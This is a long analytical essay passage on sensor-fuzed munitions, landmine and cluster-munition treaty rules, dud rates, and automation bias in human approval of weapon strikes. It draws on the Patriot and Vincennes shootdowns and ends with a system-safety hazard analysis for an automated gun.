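In these weapons, detonation also fixes the aim and fires the slug, which goes wherever the warhead is pointing when it explodes. The fuze therefore selects the vehicle to attack as well as the moment. The gunner or pilot chooses only an area, usually because somebody reported tanks there, and the weapon finishes searching it within seconds.

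The CBU-97's warheads can engage targets including tanks, missile launchers, railway locomotives and parked aircraft, and planners can change which of these get priority. A locomotive would presumably count as a match whether it was pulling passengers or ammunition. Each warhead also throws out a ring of fragments to hit people near the vehicle.

Tests of such weapons mostly measure how often they hit their targets. SADARM, an American artillery submunition of the same type, hit its target 9 times out of 42 in 1993 and 11 times out of 13 after engineers had made changes. The improvement is real, but with only 13 trials, the true hit rate after the changes could plausibly be between about 55 and 98 per cent. Measuring how often the submunition would attack a civilian vehicle such as a bus would require tests with those vehicles in its search area.

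### The five conditions in the cluster munitions treaty

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Article 2(2)(c) exempts weapons that meet all five of its conditions, which are meant to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The table applies these conditions to the weapons above and to the MAT-120, a Spanish mortar bomb.

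| Condition | SMArt 155 and BONUS | CBU-97 | MAT-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes: 2 | No: 40 | No: 21 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No: 3.4 kg | No: 0.275 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | No: explodes on impact |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to its maker |
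| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to its maker |

Whether the treaty bans the CBU-97 depends on whether its canisters or its warheads count as submunitions. The ten canisters weigh about 29 kg each, and the ban covers only submunitions lighter than 20 kg, so a lawyer could argue that the canisters are the submunitions and the weapon falls outside the ban. But the treaty defines an explosive submunition as one that works by detonating an explosive charge, which describes the 40 warheads much better than the canisters that carry them.

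The limits on number and weight keep the dangerous area small, and the last two conditions limit how long the danger lasts. Only the third condition concerns the choice of target, and it is a weak test. It requires a design that detects and engages one object but sets no standard for telling a tank from a tractor, so a submunition that reliably found and destroyed buses would meet it. Whether an attack with such a weapon is lawful depends on the general rules that protect civilians.

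### Mines

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle." Whoever lays the mine chooses its location, and the fuze then determines the victim and the moment of detonation, perhaps years later.

A sensor-fuzed shell and a mine both explode when something matches a stored condition, but the shell's condition is narrower and applies only for seconds. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists triggers for antitank mines, including pressure, sound, vibration and magnetism. A fuze that senses these cannot distinguish an army truck from a farmer's. Anti-personnel mines commonly respond to a footstep or a trip wire, so anyone can set them off.

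The law treats the same explosive differently depending on whether an operator or the victim sets it off. The American M-18 Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction, normally explodes when a soldier watching the area triggers it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Treaty, prohibits anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, so it bans a Claymore with a trip wire but not one fired only on command. Amended Protocol II is more lenient and allows directional weapons with trip wires to be used without a fenced and marked area for up to 72 hours, if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers are keeping civilians away.

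### How long the decision lasts

A mine without a time limit goes on applying its rule after the war that justified it has ended. Amended Protocol II defines three ways to stop it:

- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism destroys the mine.
- Self-neutralisation: an automatic mechanism makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in place.
- Self-deactivation: an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

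For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, the protocol also sets reliability limits. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivation feature as a back-up, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. For 10,000 activated mines:

not yet self-destructed after 30 days: at most 10% × 10,000 = 1,000

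still working after 120 days: at most 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10

If 1,000 mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up would have to disable 990 of them. The protocol sets no rate for the 90 days in between, so a field that just met both limits could contain up to 1,000 working mines for most of that time.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless soldiers keep them inside a marked, monitored and protected area. The rule for scattered antitank mines is much looser. They need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, both only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate or number of days.

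A battery that runs down makes a good back-up because it deactivates the mine without any mechanism having to work. But a deactivated mine still contains its explosive, and a person who finds one can't tell that the battery is dead, so clearance teams have to treat it as live.

Self-destruction is also dangerous because it is another explosion at a time when nobody knows who is nearby. According to an Army manual quoted by GAO, American scatterable mines destroy themselves after 80 to 100 per cent of their set time. The usual settings are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days, so a mine on the longest setting explodes between day 12 and day 15. Whoever selects the setting also chooses when people in the area will face those explosions, probably without knowing who they will be.

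### Stated dud rates and what clearance teams found

The treaty limits depend on how often the mechanisms work, and published figures for this vary widely. In the table, Gator is an air-dropped system that scatters antitank and anti-personnel mines together, RAAM is an antitank mine fired by artillery, and Volcano is another scattering system. All the figures except the last come from GAO.

| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Rate |
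|---|---|---|
| Pentagon statement | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 0.01% |
| Army field manual, 1998 | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Army study, 2000 | RAAM duds | Over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze |
| Volcano tests | Failures of all kinds | 66 of 564, or 12% |
| Clearance in Kuwait after the 1991 war | Gator duds in one sector, as a share of all Gator mines used in the war | 0.9% |
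| Pentagon statement, 2020 | Mines still active after the preset period | 0.0006% |

American forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate, about 12 of them should have failed to self-destruct, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

The contractor's count includes 746 RAAM mines, although American forces reported firing only 432. It also includes 185 artillery-fired anti-personnel mines out of a reported 432, an implausibly high share. Either the contractor misidentified some mines or American forces fired more than they recorded. Without these two types, the count still includes 1,046 Gator mines, about 90 times as many as the stated failure rate would produce, even if no other sector contained any. The Pentagon disputed the data but supplied no alternative, and a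 Pentagon official who had visited the clearance work had thought the records thorough and accurate.

The Department of Defense also objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded munitions, though GAO counts the two separately in its figures for Kuwait. A better objection is that "dud" can mean several things, including a mine that never armed. In Gator tests, 3 per cent of the antitank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines dropped in the war would never have armed, and would have remained as duds even if every armed mine had destroyed itself on time. In the Volcano tests, testers likewise classed 24 of the failures as non-hazardous because the mines had not armed, and only one as a dud that could explode.

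Former employees of the contractor told GAO that, more than a year after the war, they had seen what they took to be Gator duds explode with no apparent trigger. Unarmed mines can't explain these explosions. The former employees suspected that the desert heat had caused them.

The Pentagon's low figures come from tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, which left no live mines, but those results may not hold in the field. In the Gulf, blowing sand buried some mines and uncovered others, and Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces. The Department of Defense's 2020 *Landmine Policy* puts the chance that a mine stays active past its preset period at 6 in a million. Multiplying the older claimed failure rates for the two mechanisms, one in 10,000 and at most one in 100,000, would give one in a billion or less. The official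 figure may be higher because the department did not assume that the two fail independently.

Ordinary submunitions did worse than mines. The same contractor reported 117,845 of them unexploded in its sector. The Pentagon had previously put their dud rate at 2 to 4 per cent, but an Army study after the war estimated 8 per cent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) cites a test in which rockets cooled to −25°F left 23 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and notes that the Army had not retested the rockets at temperatures like those in the Gulf. Duds can explode when somebody moves them, and unexploded American submunitions killed or injured 80 American service members in that war, compared with 81 for landmines.

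### Mine policy in 2026

American policy on mines has loosened but keeps the time limits. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) replaced the Biden administration's restrictions on anti-personnel mines with an interim policy. It has no express geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It still forbids "persistent" mines (those without self-destruction and self-deactivation). Every activated mine, including antitank mines, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. This requirement goes further than the protocol, but the memo doesn't specify how many mines may fail.

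The memo ordered a review within 90 days, which meant by early March 2026. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch was still asking the defence secretary what the current policy was, in its open letter *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026).

By then American forces had apparently used mines again. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines* reports that three weapons experts consulted by the research group Bellingcat identified Gator antitank mines in images from Iranian state media. CBS could not verify the images, and Central Command declined to comment. American use is likely because no other party to the war is known to have the system. The mine is supposed to explode when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, but Iranian state television said several people had died and some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. GAO had recorded a similar fault decades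 earlier, when an antitank mine in a Gator test failed to explode on its proper trigger but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

Gator dispensers often carry anti-personnel mines too, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no sign of them in the images. The difference matters legally because the Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, though the United States has not joined it. The cluster munitions convention, in the United Nations text, "does not apply to mines", so even for its members a bomb that scatters dozens of antitank mines is not a cluster munition. Amended Protocol II does bind the United States, but its rules on warnings and self-destruction for such mines apply only as far as circumstances allow.

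Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. The treaty's special envoy warned at the members' meeting in December 2025 that it could lose its "teeth", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

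Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, so the withdrawals in Europe do not explain it.

The American memo also encourages the armed services to buy area-denial systems that operators can switch on when a threat is near and off when it has passed. Such a system could stay inactive while farmers crossed the field. Once it was on, though, anyone who triggered a fuze might still set off an explosion, unless each explosion also needed an operator's command. The switch would protect the farmers only while the radio link worked and somebody was watching the field.

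## Human consent and veto: when they are real

Suppose an operator watches a minefield through a camera and falls asleep. If each explosion requires the operator's consent, no mine will explode, but if the operator can only veto explosions, the mines will keep exploding and killing people.

A person who approves a shot also approves the steering, arming and detonation that follow. Their approval amounts to control only if they know what the target is, who is near it, how far the munition may search, how large an area its explosion will affect, and whether anyone can call it back. They also need enough time to check at least one fact that could change their decision. Their refusal must prevent the shot, and it must not ruin their career.

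Records can show whether operators are checking the targets that software proposes. If the software mislabels one target in ten and operators approve every target, they are not checking properly. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. It said they mostly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military disputes this and says analysts examine each target independently. If the report is right, the check could not have caught the most important error, which was marking a man as a fighter when he was not one.

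### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* grades human control on a five-level scale. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. The table lists the levels as Amoroso and Tamburrini restate them in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. It also gives Sharkey's verdict and the more permissive rule that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

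| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Normal rule |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Allowed for targets mapped in advance, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
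| 4 | A program selects and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possibly allowed for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human part | Unacceptable | Never allowed |

Sharkey rejects level 3, which many people would readily call human control, because of how people think under pressure. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reasoning, which handles routine tasks like riding a bicycle, from slow, deliberate reasoning, which requires attention and memory and breaks down easily under stress. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever has just been suggested, and ignore missing evidence. In Sharkey's examples, farm workers loading rakes onto a truck are mistaken for men loading rifles, and a man shooting at a wolf among his goats is mistaken for a hostile gunman. Someone who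 is shown a single proposed target and a button marked "approve" has little reason to deliberate.

Level 2 can fail in the same way. If the program ranks its suggestions, a hurried operator will tend to take the top one.

Sharkey makes a psychological and a legal argument against the short veto of level 4. The psychological argument is that a few seconds allow only automatic reasoning. The legal argument is that the law of armed conflict tells attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian, whereas under a veto the attack goes ahead while the operator is still in doubt. The legal argument is stronger because it would hold even if the operator had ten minutes and no distractions. But it has little force against a ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles, because its targets are not people and hesitation may sink the ship.

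Sharkey also asks that the commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" at the time of the attack. Few artillery crews have ever had that awareness, so the condition, read literally, would rule out much of ordinary warfare along with autonomous weapons. It works better as a goal than as a strict requirement. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised similar doubts about approval before the US Congress in September 2026, saying that it may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI.

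### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

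Experienced airline pilots did no better in a related study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998. The simulator gave a false engine fire warning that no other instrument supported. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, though the pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone would not prove there was a fire.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. According to Sharkey, operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), more than 500 people tried to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most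 people changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found the same tendency in medicine. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent.

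None of these people had a missile coming at them, and Holbrook's task was hard enough that accepting help was reasonable. Following an aid that is usually right is a sensible policy on average, too. It is a poor safeguard, though, because the human check exists for the occasions on which the aid is wrong. The arithmetic resembles that of two safety features in a fuze. Suppose that software wrongly labels one object in 100 as a target, and that a person judging independently would miss one in ten of those errors:

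independent check: 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 wrong attack per 1,000 objects

If the person sees the label first and goes along with 65 per cent of the errors, as the students did:

biased check: 1/100 × 0.65 = 6.5 wrong attacks per 1,000 objects

Operators can regain some independence from the computer by forming their own judgement before they see its advice. In a mock-trial experiment, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong computer advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. A weapon's display could therefore withhold the computer's label until the operator has identified the object, if there is time.

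A one-day course on AI might not reduce operators' over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI system. People with almost no knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so its evidence about training is indirect.

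### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery. The display showed the crew a missile coming at them. The Tornado did not reply to a radio query for friendly aircraft, and the British board of inquiry thought its identification equipment had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men aboard.

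The board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, which left little time to check anything. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. But they could have waited, and the board found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria also covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

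Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. This time the display showed a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes an order to bring the launchers to readiness while the system was still in automatic mode. No one ordered the battery to fire, but it fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge had practically no time to veto the shot after that order. They could have switched off automatic firing beforehand, with almost no downside, if they had realised that making the launchers ready amounted to permission to fire.

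The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found the operating procedure largely automatic and a poor match for that war, and called for more operator involvement. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose that the system mistook only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile:

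false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 8

Nearly half of all alarms would then have been false. A crew that has trained mainly on missile raids will expect almost every alarm to be real.

Sharkey cites the two shootdowns, which he dates to 2004, as errors caused by having to veto quickly. This fits the F/A-18 case fairly well, but in the Tornado case a crew gave the order to fire after the computer had proposed a target. This level 3 case supports his less popular claim that approval can be as meaningless as a veto.

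### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The information in the ship's Aegis combat system was largely correct. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code, but people in the control room told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

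The error began when an operator attributed a military identification signal to Flight 655. The signal probably came from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had just left. The US Navy's investigation concluded that some of the crew then unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and everyone aboard knew what had happened to the *Stark* fourteen months earlier.

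The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is almost nine times the 25 seconds that the time budget for a ship's gun allows for checking and deciding. In that time the crew could have read the aircraft's altitude twice and seen that it was rising. They could also have compared views with the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, who had concluded that the aircraft was no threat. Somebody consulted an airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left late. The ship sent several of its radio warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

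The display made the most useful check, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, harder than necessary. The large screens did not show altitude beside the aircraft's symbol. A smaller readout showed the current altitude but not its direction of change, so a crew member had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Later analysts noticed that the system had also changed the airliner's track number during the approach and given the old number to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

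Advising a crew to trust machines more, or to trust them less, is of little use, because more trust in the computer would have saved the airliner while less would have saved the Tornado. Both firing crews lacked a quick way to test the specific belief they were about to act on. In December 2024 the crew of the *Gettysburg* made a similar error when they mistook returning friendly jets for incoming missiles.

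### Certifying the weapon instead of hurrying the operator

Cummings draws a different lesson from such accidents. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people exercise their most meaningful control before an attack, when they decide which targets to strike and under what conditions. She would demand meaningful human certification instead of "meaningful human control."

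Her evidence is two attacks in which people were in control throughout. In April 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know. One inquiry counted 130 contributing human errors. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a flawed review had led to the wrong coordinates.

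A pilot about to release a bomb also has to fly the aircraft, find the release point and watch for enemy missiles. Cummings doubts that requiring the pilot to check for civilians as well gives them much protection. A person watching video from a camera in the weapon's nose during the last seconds before impact is no better able to protect them.

She proposes certification in two layers. Senior people certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Engineers then have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. A Tomahawk meets the standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings. Weapons that use image recognition to search for moving targets did not meet it in 2019, when the software could fail to recognize a school bus turned on its side. Image recognition has improved greatly since, but she would require manufacturers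 and armed forces to prove that a weapon meets the standard however good the technology becomes. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use such a weapon if it did prove better than people.

The Belgrade bombing is evidence against her view as well as for it, since the mistake occurred at the planning stage, which she considers the best place for human control. She concedes this but replies that accountability was at least clear. The target can also change after planning. A Tomahawk flying 1,000 miles at about 550 miles an hour arrives nearly two hours after launch, and by then families may be sheltering in a building that somebody certified as an empty barracks. A late chance to call off the attack is then valuable, even if the person using it is tired and hurried.

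Certification and late control can support each other. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* argues that oversight at the moment of use cannot fully make up for a design that does not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Designers can also give the supervisor more time. The institute's *Clarity and Consequence* discusses uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead of a piloted one and draw the enemy's fire, so that the pilot can compare sensor readings and look for civilians before striking instead of dodging missiles.

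In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping a person in the decision, using a case in which he got it wrong. Twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters. He authorised fire, but it went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three sources may have been less independent than they seemed, since everyone on the ridge was expecting an attack. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still leave the decision to a person in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Although his consent did not prevent the error, it meant that a person could answer for it, and he told his commander at once that the decision had been his.

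### Varying control with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for a single formula for human control. Strict formulas forbid useful defences against rockets, while loose ones, such as a Dutch proposal to count control at the planning stage, let a weapon select from whatever it encounters after launch. The criticism of loose formulas also applies to part of Cummings's position, although she would first require proof of the weapon's performance.

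They give three purposes for human control: to stop unlawful attacks that the machine would otherwise carry out, to leave somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent decides on matters of life and death. States would negotiate rules of the form "if the weapon has this task, in this place, and behaves in this way, then it needs at least this level of control." Levels 1 and 2 would apply unless states had agreed on an exception. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would call for higher levels of control because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

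This fits the evidence better than a single rule does. A minute of human thought adds little when a rocket is heading for a base, but a great deal when a van is heading for a checkpoint. Level 4 is the weak point. The proposal makes an exception for weapons such as the Phalanx, for which supervision and a veto might suffice, but if a ship detects a missile late, its crew has too little time to use the veto. A tank's active protection system leaves even less. The proposal as written would still allow such weapons because they nominally have a veto. It would be more honest to admit that they operate at level 5 for those few seconds, and to allow them because they shoot at projectiles close to the people they protect. States would then have to defend that exception openly, and could not extend it to other weapons simply by adding an abort button.

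The rule against level 5 would also ban the Harpy, which selects a radar to attack only after it is launched. States that have owned such weapons for decades might not give them up.

### Controls that make consent mean something

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires the interface between operator and weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

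The accidents show why these three requirements matter. A Patriot console that met the first one well would have warned its crew that readying the launchers in automatic mode would lead to a launch. An altitude trend beside the aircraft's symbol might have saved Flight 655. But an interface can meet all three requirements and still leave the operator only four seconds to decide, because none of them sets a minimum time. Nor do they require measuring how often operators catch the system's mistakes. The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive names controllability as a requirement, which CSIS explains as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. Measuring the share of errors that operators catch would be a sensible way to test it.

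An American patent, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), describes a way to build consent into a remotely operated weapon. The weapon fires only when three separate signals are present. The operator sends one to activate the automatic system and another to arm the gun or missile launcher, and the software sends the third, the trigger signal. (Arming here means making the gun or launcher able to fire, not arming the warhead's fuze.) A software fault alone should therefore not be able to fire the weapon. The operator's panel also shows whether the weapon has actually armed, not just how the switch is set.

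The three separate signals protect against faults, but they don't prevent an operator from approving an attack on a school through bad judgement. The operator decides from still images, a map and a threat category, all from the same software that generates the approval request. The most important signals travel over a very reliable radio link with little capacity, which is presumably why the images are still. A designer who chooses the most reliable link may therefore have to give the operator a poorer view of the target.

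In the same design, the operator's approval can expire. Before firing, the software checks that the approval arrived within a time limit and that tracking of the target has not been interrupted since the request. It also requires higher confidence in the track while it waits for approval, and the designers suggest that approval could lapse if the target leaves a set area. These conditions guard against a track swap, in which an approval for one car passes to another, provided that the software detects the interruption.

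How long consent should last depends on how fast the scene can change. If a warhead can kill at 50 metres, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second can enter the danger area from its edge and reach the target in:

50 m ÷ 1.5 m/s ≈ 33 s

A car moving at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres in 5 seconds, so the people in a street may have changed within half a minute of the operator approving an attack. Setting a short time limit on each approval means some attacks are missed, because the operator has to look again each time an approval expires.

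### When the link drops

In the patent's design, a severe fault in any communication channel removes the signal that channel carries and puts the weapon in a safe state. This is easy for a gun on a ground vehicle, because a gun that does nothing endangers only the troops it was protecting. A munition in the air has no equivalent safe state, because it must attack, circle, fly home or come down somewhere, and each of these can hurt people.

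Jamming makes it harder to choose what a supervised weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. If the weapon aborts, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it continues, jamming removes the operator's veto, and the enemy can choose when the weapon becomes unsupervised. A weapon that needs consent for each target fails more safely, because it cannot begin a new attack without hearing from the operator.

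A reasonable compromise is to let a munition finish attacking the individual target an operator approved, within a short limit, but forbid it to look for another. The munition then goes to a place planners chose beforehand. The 2012 version of the American directive similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing contact, from selecting and engaging targets that no authorised operator had selected. Under the current definitions, a weapon designed to select and engage such targets would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

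### Approval that the weapon could do without

Altius drones reportedly need an operator's approval but could operate without it, according to Just Security, which shows how much human control can depend on procedure. In TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), Anduril says that a human operator keeps "custody of key decisions", including the order to strike an identified target, and that onboard software manages the final phase after that order.

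In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier supervised a pair of the drones. The drones located an air defence site, the soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software then reassigned the second drone to inspect the damage. If Anduril's description is accurate, the soldier gave real consent. It is less clear whether the soldier can still veto the strike after authorising it. Anduril also advertises "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution", which is hard to reconcile with software managing the final phase unless the operator can still abort.

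The number of drones per operator matters as much as the button. TWZ reports that in a 2022 US Army test, one operator controlled four waves of seven Altius drones as they hunted simulated targets. If all seven drones in a wave found something within the same minute, the operator would have less than nine seconds for each. Giving every target the 25 seconds in the time budget would take almost three minutes, while the last drone circled a target it could already attack. A commander who found that wait intolerable could end it by changing the procedure, without altering the drones.

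## Safety engineering and testing of the whole chain

A weapon can pass separate checks on aiming, firing, arming and detonation and still kill the wrong people. Suppose an automatic gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone. It then aims accurately and fires at the right instant, and its shells arm at a safe distance and burst beside the helicopter. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm, in this case the death of the crew, and work backwards through everything that has to happen to cause it.

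### A hazard analysis for one gun

A hypothetical gun guards a base against small drones. Radar and cameras find objects, and software trained on images labels each one as a drone, a bird or an aircraft. A computer aims the gun. In consent mode the gun fires only after an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. The computer also sets when each shell bursts. Helicopters use a landing pad inside the fence, and a village lies two kilometres to the east.

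The main American standard for this analysis is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. This definition covers shooting down the helicopter but not destroying an enemy drone, which is intentional. Analysts would list at least three hazards for this gun: it may hit a friendly aircraft, its shells may land on the village, and a shell may explode beside the crew.

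The gun can hit a helicopter only if the software mislabels it, the gun has permission to fire, and the barrel is free to point along the flight path. Suppose that the software mislabels the helicopter on one flight in 100, that the crew leaves automatic mode on during one flight in ten, and that nothing blocks the barrel:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1 wrong attack per 1,000 flights

At five flights a day, the gun would fire at a helicopter about once every 200 days. A better fuze would not make this less frequent, because its independent arming features only protect the crew from their own shells. An analyst who counted the safeguards in the chain without checking which hazard each one addresses would overestimate the helicopter's protection.

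The multiplication also assumes that the two causes are unrelated. But a crew is most likely to switch on automatic mode during a drone raid, when helicopters may be coming in low and fast to collect the wounded, at angles that were rare in the software's training data. The real rate could be several times higher.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". A gun that never fired would have none of these hazards, but it would not meet that definition because it would leave the base undefended.

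### How the standard ranks hazards and remedies

MIL-STD-882E rates each hazard by severity and probability. The worst severity category, "catastrophic", covers any death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists is "improbable", generally less than one in a million. A catastrophic hazard that is likely to occur sometime in a weapon's life is a High risk. Even an improbable one is a Medium risk, and it stops being rated as a risk only when it is removed.

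This scale puts an accident that kills one gunner in the same category as one that kills 290 airline passengers. A programme can use a different scale with formal approval, and it has good reason to ask for one if its weapon can repeat a mistake quickly.

The standard also ranks remedies from most to least effective. The examples here are for the helicopter hazard.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
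| Choose a design without the hazard | Protect the base with nets instead of a gun |
| Alter the design to reduce the harm or its likelihood | Use a gun with a shorter range |
| Add an engineered feature | Fit a barrier that keeps the barrel off the flight path |
| Add a warning | Sound an alarm when a helicopter approaches |
| Rely on signs, procedures and training | Tell the crew to switch off automatic mode before each flight |

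Programmes should avoid relying on the last row alone for hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 came close to relying on it alone, because its main protection was the crew's understanding of what would happen if they readied the launchers in automatic mode.

An operator's veto belongs in the bottom two rows because it works only if something alerts the operator and the operator has trained to respond. Consent ranks higher if the gun physically cannot fire without it, but it still depends on the operator's judgement. Under the standard, a barrier would rank above human supervision, though public debate often treats supervision as the strongest protection a weapon can have.

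Some risk will remain after all this, and an official with the right authority has to accept it before the weapon exposes anyone to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also agree. Analysts have to consider harm to the public, including the villagers, but nobody represents the villagers when officials accept the risk.

### Grading software by how much it controls

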